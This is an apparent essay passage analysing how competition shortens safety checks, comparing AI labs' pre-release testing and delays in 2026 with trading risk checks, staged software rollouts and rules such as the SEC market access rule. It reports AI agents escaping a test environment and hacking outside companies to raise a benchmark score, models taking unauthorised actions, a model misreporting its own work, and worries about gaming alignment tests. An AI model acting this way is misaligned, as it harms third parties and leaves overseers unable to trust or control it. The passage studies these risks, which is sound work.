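Some safety reports have arrived late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a summary of its safety tests about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model. Without a report, outsiders can't judge the tests before people start using the model, though the company may still have run them.

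### Promises that depend on rivals

In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with what *The Voluntary Brake* describes as a more flexible system of roadmaps and reports. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

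If Anthropic has a lead, the new policy still requires it to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until the lead is gone. A company two months ahead would have to wait at most about two months, and less if its rivals sped up. Under this rule, a shorter half-life weakens the safety check even if nobody at the company is tempted to break a promise.

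OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Such a clause is defensible when the danger is misuse, because refusing criminals at OpenAI protects fewer people if they can already get help from a rival's model. The argument is much weaker when the danger is a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because a second unsafe model can cause another disaster. The clause might also discourage rivals from cutting safeguards, as the threat of retaliation does in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But the clause applies only after a release, so it would not deter a rival from using a dangerous model in secret.

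Companies also judge for themselves whether they have crossed the thresholds in their policies. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The disagreement could be honest, since both sides found much of the evidence ambiguous. Still, a company that loses time by declaring a threshold crossed has a reason to read ambiguous evidence favourably.

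### Delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published a letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, according to Lawfare. In the second half of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down several times.

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

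Anthropic paused some training after its Claude models took unauthorised actions. It stopped work on new product features and moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step, but that companies were still not using the extra time to build serious preventive controls.

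OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models in September, after disclosing more cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. A week later it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was worse in two other ways. It was less honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without asking permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

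Anthropic's six-week delay, announced on 30 November, did not follow an incident. The company said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. At the half-lives estimated above for leading labs, a lab that lost six weeks of its lead would lose 18 to 31 percent of a fixed prize. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened.

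### Whether the delays refute the argument

Like the hold on Mythos, these decisions show that competition does not always override caution. Some are stronger evidence than others against the narrower argument that a short half-life tempts companies to cut checks.

OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests had found a problem. In the first worked example, a test saved the company $15 million on average, but once a test has found a serious fault, releasing the product anyway would cost most of $500 million. Holding back a model that has failed a test is therefore much easier than continuing to test one that has passed so far. OpenAI also expected its next models to be more capable, so it was giving up one model's sales until a successor was ready, without giving up its competitive position.

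A company that acts on bad results may still be tempted to make the tests easier to pass. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, warns in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can't easily tell whether a model's good scores on alignment tests reflect safer behaviour or only practice at such tests. So a company could spend just as long on a test but learn less from it.

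Anthropic's November delay is better counter-evidence, because the company chose to wait without having found a specific fault. But it is hard to know how much Anthropic gave up by waiting. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that faking a delay would be risky after such a public announcement, because an employee would probably expose it.

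The share price is weak evidence that waiting cost Anthropic little. The company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and rumours spread that weekend that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may have cared more about that than about six weeks of pretraining, or taken the delay as a sign that the company felt secure in its lead. Anthropic could also keep selling its existing models, so the delay would reduce its income only later.

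Three conditions had changed since 2023. Public alarm was much greater. Employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading. Companies also had more to lose from an accident, because their models had begun breaking into real organisations' systems. Finally, the two companies were slowing down in the same months, so each lost less ground to the other. A different commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that US companies were also less worried about Chinese rivals because they had made their models harder to distil.

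Each of these changes affects one of the argument's premises. Larger expected losses make a check worth more to the person deciding, and a company loses less by waiting when its rival slows down. Public alarm can do both, since it threatens careless companies with regulation and makes staff and customers more likely to reward careful ones. If Amodei is right that good practice spreads through recruitment, caution would also be less of a disadvantage.

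Amodei also argues that Anthropic influences other companies more when it is in the lead, which is a reason not to wait too long. He admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that a company can also set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when this hurts it in the near term, and sometimes does not.

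If the argument is right, the delays should get shorter if public alarm fades or a rival pulls ahead. This prediction could turn out to be wrong, which matters because every delay could otherwise be explained away by saying that conditions must have changed. If a competitor released a clearly better model in January and Anthropic then extended its delay, that would be strong evidence that its caution does not depend on a secure lead.

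### When the model is already at work

The testing times above all end at public release, but a company may use a model long before then. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that staff could misuse a model, the model could act against the company's wishes while in use there, and thieves could steal it from storage. A test that finishes just before release comes too late to prevent any of these.

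The incidents of 2026 made this objection more persuasive. During a test before release, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, so the test itself was the dangerous step. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, concluded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that companies have often not applied safeguards to the models they use internally.

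*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from 2026, argues that delaying release can do harm. Companies use their newest models to help build the next ones, so a model with the wrong goals could pass them on to its successors before any release test. Until release, the public and most outside researchers can study only older models. A longer gap between internal use and release leaves society less prepared and gives the company's leaders more power. The essay recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

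Its main example is Mythos, which Anthropic began using internally on 24 February. The essay considers the delay in releasing it after that unnecessary, because the model was not capable enough to pose a large risk of global catastrophe. But a model can enable serious cyberattacks without threatening a global catastrophe. The essay accepts that holding a model back probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that a public release lets rivals distil the model or use it for their own research. Withholding Mythos may therefore have been right as a precaution against cyberattacks while doing nothing about the risks of using the model inside the company.

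This also affects how much we can infer from the four-month hold about what Anthropic would give up for safety. The company lost sales, but its researchers could use Mythos throughout, and rivals could not easily copy it. A check on release may survive partly because a company gives up much less than it would under a check on internal use.

AI now contributes so much to research that withholding it from staff could greatly slow their work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers roughly tenfold for the overall pace of progress to have doubled. The effect on researchers must be larger because progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments, and because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. The tenfold figure depends on a simple model of research, though it is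 close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally.

Withholding only the newest model from researchers would delay progress less, because they could keep using the previous one. If the new model made overall progress a fifth faster, a 30-day wait would lose six days of progress at the old speed, and if it doubled the speed, the same wait would lose 30 days. An internal check therefore loses more progress when the new model is a larger improvement, and larger improvements also most need checking. Anthropic's experimental wait before using a new model to improve later ones lasts only 14 days.

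In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that labs be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research. Brinton calculates from METR's data that from late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one on the company's capability index. The rule would close that gap and let outsiders see the models the company was using. But every day of testing before release would then slow the company's research as well as its sales, so a company that adopted the rule while its rivals did not would have a stronger reason to cut testing short.

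## Faster checks and staged releases

When a check takes too long, an organisation can save time without dropping it. It can make the check faster, run it while the product is still in development, or release the product to a few people while the check finishes. Each approach reduces the value lost while the check runs, which is the subject of the argument's first premise.

### Risk checks in nanoseconds

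Naked access was attractive because it saved microseconds. Firms can now run pre-trade risk checks on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure for one task. *FinHardBench* (2026), a test of whether language models can design such circuits, places the check between computing a trading signal and sending the order.

The check compares a few numbers with preset limits. WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed to Provide Ultra-Fast Risk Checks to LSE* lists limits on an order's quantity, value and price. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) also offers limits on a firm's total credit. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, European firms must cap the number of messages they send and throttle algorithms that execute repeatedly.

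A-Team Insight reports that the vendor Fixnetix advertised more than 20 such checks in under 100 nanoseconds, in a system that took at least 740 nanoseconds to handle an order. Another vendor claims its checks take under 60 nanoseconds, according to WatersTechnology's *NanoSpeed Launches CME-Certified Ultra-Fast FPGA*.

Suppose the advantage in a race is worth £2 and has a half-life of 5 microseconds. A 10-microsecond check loses 75 percent of it, or £1.50. A 100-nanosecond check loses 1.4 percent, or about 3 pence, so skipping it is hardly worth the risk of a runaway algorithm. Fixnetix's chief technology officer said in 2012 that choices between speed and risk were "a thing of the past" (Flanagan, 2012, *Hardware Speeds Pre-Trade Risk*).

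That is true only if the races don't speed up too. With a half-life of 50 nanoseconds, a firm running the 100-nanosecond check would again lose 75 percent of its advantage. Firms at Eurex are already competing over 6.4 nanoseconds. STAC, which runs benchmarks for the finance industry, has measured a reaction time of 13.9 nanoseconds from the last piece of market data to the start of an order. That test used simulated orders, and a real trading strategy would probably take longer, but a 60-nanosecond check is no longer short by comparison.

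An exchange can avoid this problem by checking every order itself, as in London, so that firms can't gain speed by going without limits. One US exchange described this arrangement in a filing with the SEC. NYSE Arca, another US exchange, said in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (Federal Register, 2023) that its checks added a negligible delay. It also warned that they were meant to supplement, not replace, firms' own controls.

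Simple limits can miss large errors. Knight Capital's 4 million accidental trades averaged about $1,700 each, so a limit on the size of a single order would probably have passed nearly all of them. Stopping them required a running total. A fast chip also doesn't help if the limit is set too high. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* recommends cumulative checks and regular tests of the limits against real trading data.

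Such a chip also cannot judge whether a trade makes sense. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, cites a simulation in which a language model took 0.71 to 1.30 seconds per trading decision, at least seven million times as long as the 100-nanosecond check. The model's trading results improved when it answered faster, even with some loss of quality. Any check that needs judgement therefore has to happen before the race to trade begins.

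A review by the European Union's markets regulator found that most investment firms had pre-trade checks, though Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that firms did not always implement them robustly. As in Britain, firms cannot legally drop the checks.

### Test groups and automatic rollback

A staged release gives a change to a small group of users first and widens access as evidence comes in. Engineers call the first group a canary and the later ones rings. The first users benefit immediately, and their experience serves as a check for everyone else. If errors rise, an automatic system or the engineers halt the release and restore the previous version (a rollback).

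Microsoft makes hundreds of changes a day to the software behind its cloud service, Azure. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the program that monitors these changes. Each change goes to a test environment, then to canary and pilot groups, and then to progressively larger regions. The program compares faults before and after the change, identifies which of several simultaneous changes probably caused the faults, and stops that change.

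Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs customers' virtual machines, and no bad release of that software caused a serious outage. It stopped 99.2 percent of suspicious releases before they reached the main network. It also more than halved the time to deploy a change, partly because engineers no longer had to investigate so many alarms by e-mail. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft and were evaluating their own system, but their results suggest that a more effective check can also take less time.

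The system also stayed in use under some pressure. One team was sure that its update hadn't caused the faults Gandalf detected, and the release manager asked to bypass the halt. Gandalf stopped the update again in the pilot regions, and the team then found that the update was the cause. When Azure had to protect millions of machines quickly from the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws, engineers kept Gandalf running and made it more sensitive, accepting more false alarms.

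Most catastrophic faults on Azure appear within an hour of a change, but some take much longer. One update to network software caused crashes 24 to 72 hours later. Gandalf therefore makes quick decisions from the first hour's data and keeps checking for slower faults for 30 days.

### Reforms after the CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike released its sensor software in stages before July 2024. The company's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* explains that employees received each new version first, followed by early adopters, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty July update was detection content, which did not go through these stages.

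CrowdStrike now sends new content to a canary group and then to successive rings, collecting data for a set period before each expansion. Customers can choose when and where they receive it. By July 2025 they could also lock computers to a particular version, according to CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025). The sensor can now detect when a computer crashes repeatedly and switch to a safe mode.

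That last change matters because a rollback may not reach a computer that crashes every time it starts. In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security Exec Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment Practices*, Microsoft security executive David Weston recalled that some customers had to take helicopters to oil rigs to repair their machines. Microsoft has since built a recovery system that lets a computer download a repair even when Windows won't start.

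Microsoft also began requiring security vendors in its partnership programme to release updates gradually, in rings, and monitor the results (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). Weston told CRN that vendors that don't meet the requirements can't be partners and lose the access that comes with partnership. By mid-2025, dozens of vendors had complied and others were still changing their products.

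Microsoft is also helping vendors move their software out of the Windows kernel. Weston considers staging more important, because software outside the kernel can still delete a vital file. Staging limits how many computers any fault affects.

### One percent for an hour

Suppose CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to a random 1 percent of the 8.5 million computers that crashed, expanded to 10 percent after an hour, and sent it to the rest an hour later. If the first crashes had appeared within an hour, the company could have stopped with 85,000 computers affected. CrowdStrike corrected the file in 78 minutes (VentureBeat, *How CrowdStrike's 78-minute outage reshaped enterprise cybersecurity*), which was quick but too late because the file had gone to everyone at once.

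The benefit depends on how soon the fault appears:

| Time from installation to the first crashes | Computers that have the file by then |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 hour | 85,000 |
| 90 minutes | 850,000 |
| 3 hours | 8.5 million |

In the last two cases, a rollback could still save many computers if it reached them before they crashed. With the invented costs used earlier for CrowdStrike's updates, stopping at 1 percent saves an average of about $421,000 per update, almost as much as an hour's laboratory test, and nobody has to think of the right test beforehand. But customers outside the first group have to wait for the new protection.

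The first group also has to resemble the rest. Weston says the rings need a suitable mix of hardware and locations. One Azure fault appeared only in a region of France, after the change had passed every earlier stage. Gandalf stopped the change after it had affected just three customer subscriptions.

The safest people to test a release on may not be typical users. Microsoft suggests that customers update their less valuable machines first. That reduces the harm from a bad update, but a spare laptop may not reveal a fault that would stop a hospital's server.

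### A fast path around the stages

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar gap in its staged releases. It released software gradually, starting with its own employees, but sent configuration changes to its whole network within seconds. On 18 November 2025, one of these changes disrupted the network for more than two hours. Cloudflare began extending staged release to configuration but had not finished when a second outage occurred on 5 December.

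Cloudflare engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. They released the main change gradually, then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle it. They turned the tool off through the instant configuration system, which triggered a years-old bug. For about 25 minutes, the bug affected customers accounting for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025).

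The rush to fix the React flaw only partly explains the outage. The engineers released the urgent fix in stages, but a different change caused the outage. That change only turned off a tool nobody needed at the time, so delaying it by an hour would probably have done little harm. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concluded that near-instant deployment was useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

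By May 2026 Cloudflare was releasing most configuration changes in stages, with automatic rollback. A later post in Cloudflare's *Code Orange* series reports that one service, which releases to non-paying customers first, began more than 50 releases in seven days. Several releases can be at different stages at once, so staging doesn't have to make changes less frequent.

### Testing during development

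Both companies also moved some checks into development, where they add no delay when an update is urgent. CrowdStrike's tools now check that the number of input fields is correct whenever engineers build the sensor, which would have caught the mismatch five months before the outage. Cloudflare uses AI to review new code against a set of engineering rules. It says these rules would have prevented both of its outages, though it wrote them with the benefit of hindsight.

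An AI company can likewise test versions of a model during training. Suppose it could complete 20 days of a 30-day test before training ends. With a fixed prize of $100 million and a half-life of 60 days, the cost of waiting would fall from $29 million to $11 million. The company would still have to repeat any test whose result later training might change.

Some evaluators told Axios that outsiders should test models during training instead of just before release. Marius Hobbhahn favors this for safety rather than speed, because a model can do harm before it is released. Earlier testing could reveal a dangerous model sooner, but it also means running a model that is less well understood. Lawrence Chan thinks earlier tests, better monitoring and tighter test environments would all help, but that something much smarter than its designers is hard to contain.

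For AI, this is still mainly a proposal. There is no comparison like Azure's to show how many faults early testing finds, or whether companies would keep the final test as thorough once they had tested earlier versions.

### Giving Mythos to selected users

In April 2026, before the general release of its Mythos-class models in June, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities, the company's first for a model that it was not selling generally.

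Willison (2026) agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 150 more organisations would receive access, and that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. These discoveries are good evidence that defenders used the time, though finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it.

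Early users captured some of the advantage. WaveSpeed's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* lists Microsoft, Google, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the launch partners. These companies could secure their own products before smaller competitors had the same tool. The Linux Foundation was also a partner, and the public benefits too when a partner fixes software that many people use. But a small vendor outside the programme had to wait while attackers' models improved.

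A limited release reduces Anthropic's losses from waiting only to the extent that the chosen users provide the revenue or experience that a general release would have brought. Anthropic may also give up some secrecy, since Google competes with it in AI.

Limited use is a poor way to discover rare harms. Suppose 200 organisations each make 1,000 requests a day for 60 days, for a total of 12 million requests. A failure that occurs once in a million requests would appear about 12 times. One that occurs once in a billion would have a 1.2 percent chance of appearing. After public release, that rarer failure could happen every day if people made billions of requests a day.

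Criminal misuse is even less likely to appear, because Anthropic chose partners it trusted. Months without an attack by a vetted bank or software company are little evidence of what a criminal would do with the same model. Project Glasswing therefore did more to give defenders a head start than to test whether the model was safe to release.

Anthropic later divided access by what users could do as well as by who they were. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* describes the public Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable refuses high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences, or passes them to other Claude models. Anthropic can therefore sell most of the model's abilities immediately and restrict only the most dangerous ones, which should greatly reduce what it loses by being cautious. This approach works only if users can't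 get around the safeguards.

### Harm that is visible, small and reversible

Staging protects later users only if harm in the first group is visible before the next group joins. Knight Capital installed its new software on a few servers at a time, but the new function received no orders until launch day, so those stages could not show how it would behave. A fault that takes two days to appear still takes two days when the half-life of an advantage falls to a week, so a company in a hurry can weaken this check by shortening the stages, even if it keeps the same number.

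A staged release also works only if the early harm is small. A software crash usually affects only the computer where it happens, so giving an update to 1 percent of computers limits the harm to about 1 percent of what a full release would cause. That doesn't hold for an AI model that helps one user make a biological weapon, or one that escapes from a test environment and attacks other companies. A single case in the first group to get the model could harm people who never used it.

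Finally, the harm has to be reversible. Engineers can restore the previous version of a program, and an AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. But nobody can take back data that an attacker has copied or a model that outsiders have downloaded. For harms like these, the check has to come before the first user gets access.

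## Rules that make every competitor wait

A staged release catches irreversible harms too late, so a company whose product could cause them has to finish its safety check before anyone uses the product. A rule that binds every competitor makes this easier because it changes the argument's fourth premise, that rivals will not wait.

### The same delay for one firm or for two

Suppose two firms finish similar products on the same day. Whoever releases first earns $100 million and the other earns $40 million. If they release together, each has an even chance of the larger sum, so each expects $70 million. A 30-day test would save a firm $15 million in expected accident costs.

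| | Firm B tests | Firm B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests** | A: $70 million, B: $70 million | A: $40 million, B: $85 million |
| **Firm A skips the test** | A: $85 million, B: $40 million | A: $55 million, B: $55 million |

Each firm earns $15 million more by skipping the test, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it and earn $55 million each. If a rule required both to test, each would earn $70 million.

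A common delay also preserves a lead. If A is ready ten days before B, they release on days 0 and 10 without a rule. If a rule makes both test for 30 days, they release on days 30 and 40, and A keeps its ten-day lead. If only A tests, it releases 20 days after B. In Gan's model of three labs, too, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe far more than one lab's restraint does.

Firms are still tempted to cheat under the rule, because one that secretly skips the test while its rival obeys gains $15 million. If an inspector catches one cheat in five, the fine has to exceed $75 million to make cheating unprofitable. If the inspector catches every cheat, any fine above $15 million is enough. The fine also has to grow with the prize. If coming first were worth $200 million, cheating would gain a firm $65 million, and the fine would have to exceed $325 million if the inspector caught one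 cheat in five.

### The market access rule

Rule 15c3-5, which traders call the market access rule, ended naked access (trading without a broker's checks). Brokers had until July 2011 to comply.

SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker's systems to stop an order before it reaches the exchange if the order exceeds a preset credit or capital limit, appears to be a mistake, or breaks a pre-trade regulation. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, so it can no longer rely on a client's assurance that the client runs its own. There are narrow exceptions. A broker may hand some checks to a client that is also a registered broker and better placed to run them, and brokers that only route orders between markets need only the check for mistakes. According to the SEC's guide for small firms, *Rule 15c3-5*, every broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and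 its chief executive must personally certify that the controls comply with the rule.

The SEC accepted that fast, direct access had benefits and did not impose a fixed delay. It applied one set of obligations across all exchanges and alternative trading systems (private venues that match orders), partly so that business would not move to wherever controls were weakest. Nearly all of the 47 comment letters supported the goal, though several asked for changes. Support for a goal is easy to express, so the letters are weak evidence, but they fit the two-firm example. A broker that would lose clients if it alone insisted on a check loses few when every broker has to insist on it.

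The Market Access Rule requires a check, not a fixed delay, so a broker with a faster check still has an advantage. Brokers who had competed by leaving out the check could now compete by running it on nanosecond chips, which is a much safer way to save time. Markets Media's *Market Access Rule a Byproduct of High Speed Trading* links these chips to the rule.

### Limits too high to stop anything

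The rule was less successful at making brokers choose good limits. No firm-wide limit stopped Knight Capital's accidental trades, and in 2013 the firm paid a $12 million penalty in the first case under the rule. In 2014 Wedbush Securities admitted violations and paid $2.44 million. Most of its clients with market access sent orders through trading platforms Wedbush did not control, so Wedbush was responsible for checks whose settings its clients could change.

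Merrill Lynch had its own controls but set some of them far too high to work. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it allowed a single order of up to 5 million shares, about 63 days' trading. The regulator linked such failures to at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014, and Merrill paid $12.5 million in 2016.

A computer compares an order with 5 million as quickly as with 50,000, so speed does not explain such a high limit. Merrill more likely wanted to avoid blocking genuine orders or had never adjusted the number. The rule requires "appropriate" thresholds but lets brokers choose them. An inspector can easily see whether an order passes through a broker's check, but must use judgement to decide whether the check is adequate.

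The fines were also small. Merrill's was about a fortieth of what a firm could collect in a year by winning a tenth of all latency races. Brokers probably gave up naked access less because of the fines than because it was hard to hide from the exchanges and a regulator could put them out of business by revoking their registration.

### Exchanges that make tiny leads worthless

Firms still race on speed under the market access rule. Some exchanges have tried to remove the reward for being a few microseconds faster, which would also remove the reward for skipping a check.

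The US exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. As in the two-firm example, an equal delay does not change who arrives first. The delay helps because IEX itself doesn't wait. It tracks prices elsewhere as they change and uses the 350 microseconds to update pegged orders, which investors have asked it to keep in line with the market. Those orders no longer carry the out-of-date price by the time a fast trader's order emerges from the coil.

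At first the delay protected only pegged orders. A firm that posted an ordinary fixed-price offer had to send its cancellation through the same coil as its rivals' orders, so a rival's order could still arrive first. In 2020 IEX added a type of order that shifts to a safer price whenever a formula predicts that the market is about to move.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a more thorough change, the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then matches them all at one price. The London firm in the earlier example would usually have until the end of the interval to cancel its out-of-date offer. Being 10 microseconds slower than its rivals would matter only if the news arrived in one particular 10-microsecond slice of the interval, or about once in 10,000 times. Even then, several rivals would want the same cheap share and would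 have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards the share's new value.

Batches would therefore protect risk checks as well. The 10-microsecond check that cost £1.50 in a £2 race would make only about one order in 10,000 miss its batch, for an average loss of about 0.02 pence.

Aquilina and colleagues estimated that eliminating latency races would reduce the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by about 17 percent. They based this estimate on races they counted on a continuous market, not on data from a market that had switched to batches. Adoption of batch trading has been limited. Cboe runs short auctions alongside its continuous markets in Europe and the United States. Taiwan's stock exchange used to match orders in batches every few seconds but moved to continuous trading in 2020.

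Evidence on delays is more direct. When IEX applied to become a full exchange, rivals including Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange objected that brokers would have to send orders to prices they could not reach immediately. Market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, also warned of out-of-date quotes. The regulator decided that such a small delay was acceptable and approved IEX in 2016. In *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (2018), Edwin Hu, an economist at the regulator, found no sign that the change had harmed the wider market. The New York Stock Exchange's parent also put the same delay on one of its smaller exchanges, but dropped it after about two years.

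Delays that apply to only some traders are more contentious. From 2015 the Canadian exchange Alpha delayed most orders by one to three milliseconds, but exempted certain orders that post new offers. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that fast market makers benefited at the expense of traders on other exchanges. Anderson and colleagues (2018), at the Bank of Canada, found little effect on trading costs across the whole market. The US regulator rejected a similar one-sided delay at a Cboe exchange in 2020, but allowed IEX's new order type the same year. The market maker Citadel Securities challenged the IEX decision, and a court upheld it in 2022.

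IEX handled only a few percent of US share trading in its first years, so the races continued elsewhere. Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim argue that the large exchanges have little reason to end them, because they earn money by selling fast data and connections. An exchange can delay everyone who trades there, but traders who profit from speed can go somewhere else, and only a regulator can impose a delay on all the exchanges.

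### Waiting before an AI model improves its successor

No published rule yet makes every leading AI company wait. In June 2026 a US presidential order created a 30-day window for security agencies to examine new models, but companies can decline and the government cannot block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). A stronger framework followed in the autumn, but according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), the administration had not published it as of mid-October, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

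Amodei wants a law that would initially make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The proposal aims to keep recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors, from running faster than people can follow.

Anthropic's own version lasts 14 days and has several exceptions. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the company's researchers can keep using older models for any purpose and can use the new one immediately for safety and security work. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that Amodei may lengthen the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure from investors as well as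 rivals.

Two analyses estimate how much such waits would slow AI. One comes from Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the response of the AI Futures Project, and the other from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
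|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges, and those for 60 to 90 days assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. Under the same model of AI progress, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

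A fixed wait holds back more progress as research speeds up. If research doubles in speed, a 60-day wait keeps researchers from using improvements that would once have taken 120 days to make. This is useful if the aim is to stop a runaway acceleration, and Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. But it also means that a company gains more by breaking the rule when the rule matters most.

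### Which models count, and who would know

The market access rule drew a clear boundary, since an order either passes through the broker's check or doesn't. The venue receiving an order can also see which broker sent it, and a single regulator can punish all the brokers. These features let the rule end naked access even though many brokers set poor limits. A waiting period for AI would need a substitute for each feature.

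Training a model produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, so the date a model becomes "new" is open to dispute. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests starting the waiting period when a company sends an auditor a checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the model's weights. Changing the weights changes the hash, so a company can't file an early version and then use a better one. Until the wait ends, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing, though they may continue to train it. The wait would be 10 days at first and might later rise to 90.

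A company might also try to avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count. In annawang's design, auditors compare each new checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so small steps add up until the rule applies. A company that wrongly claims an exemption pays a penalty, though annawang leaves the amount open. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early for a specific incident, such as a model already causing damage. A higher authority would then confirm or cancel the decision.

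A hash shows which model a company has declared, but not whether its researchers are secretly using another. To check that, someone has to see what runs on the company's computers. Amodei calls embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Even they would face hard cases, because much safety work also improves models. A researcher who uses the new model to find out why it cheats on tests may learn how to train a more capable successor. An exception for safety research is sensible, but it makes permitted work harder to distinguish from prohibited work.

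In the two-firm example, if a company can plausibly argue that half of its violations were safety research, the fine has to be twice as large to deter it.

### Competition law, small companies and incumbents

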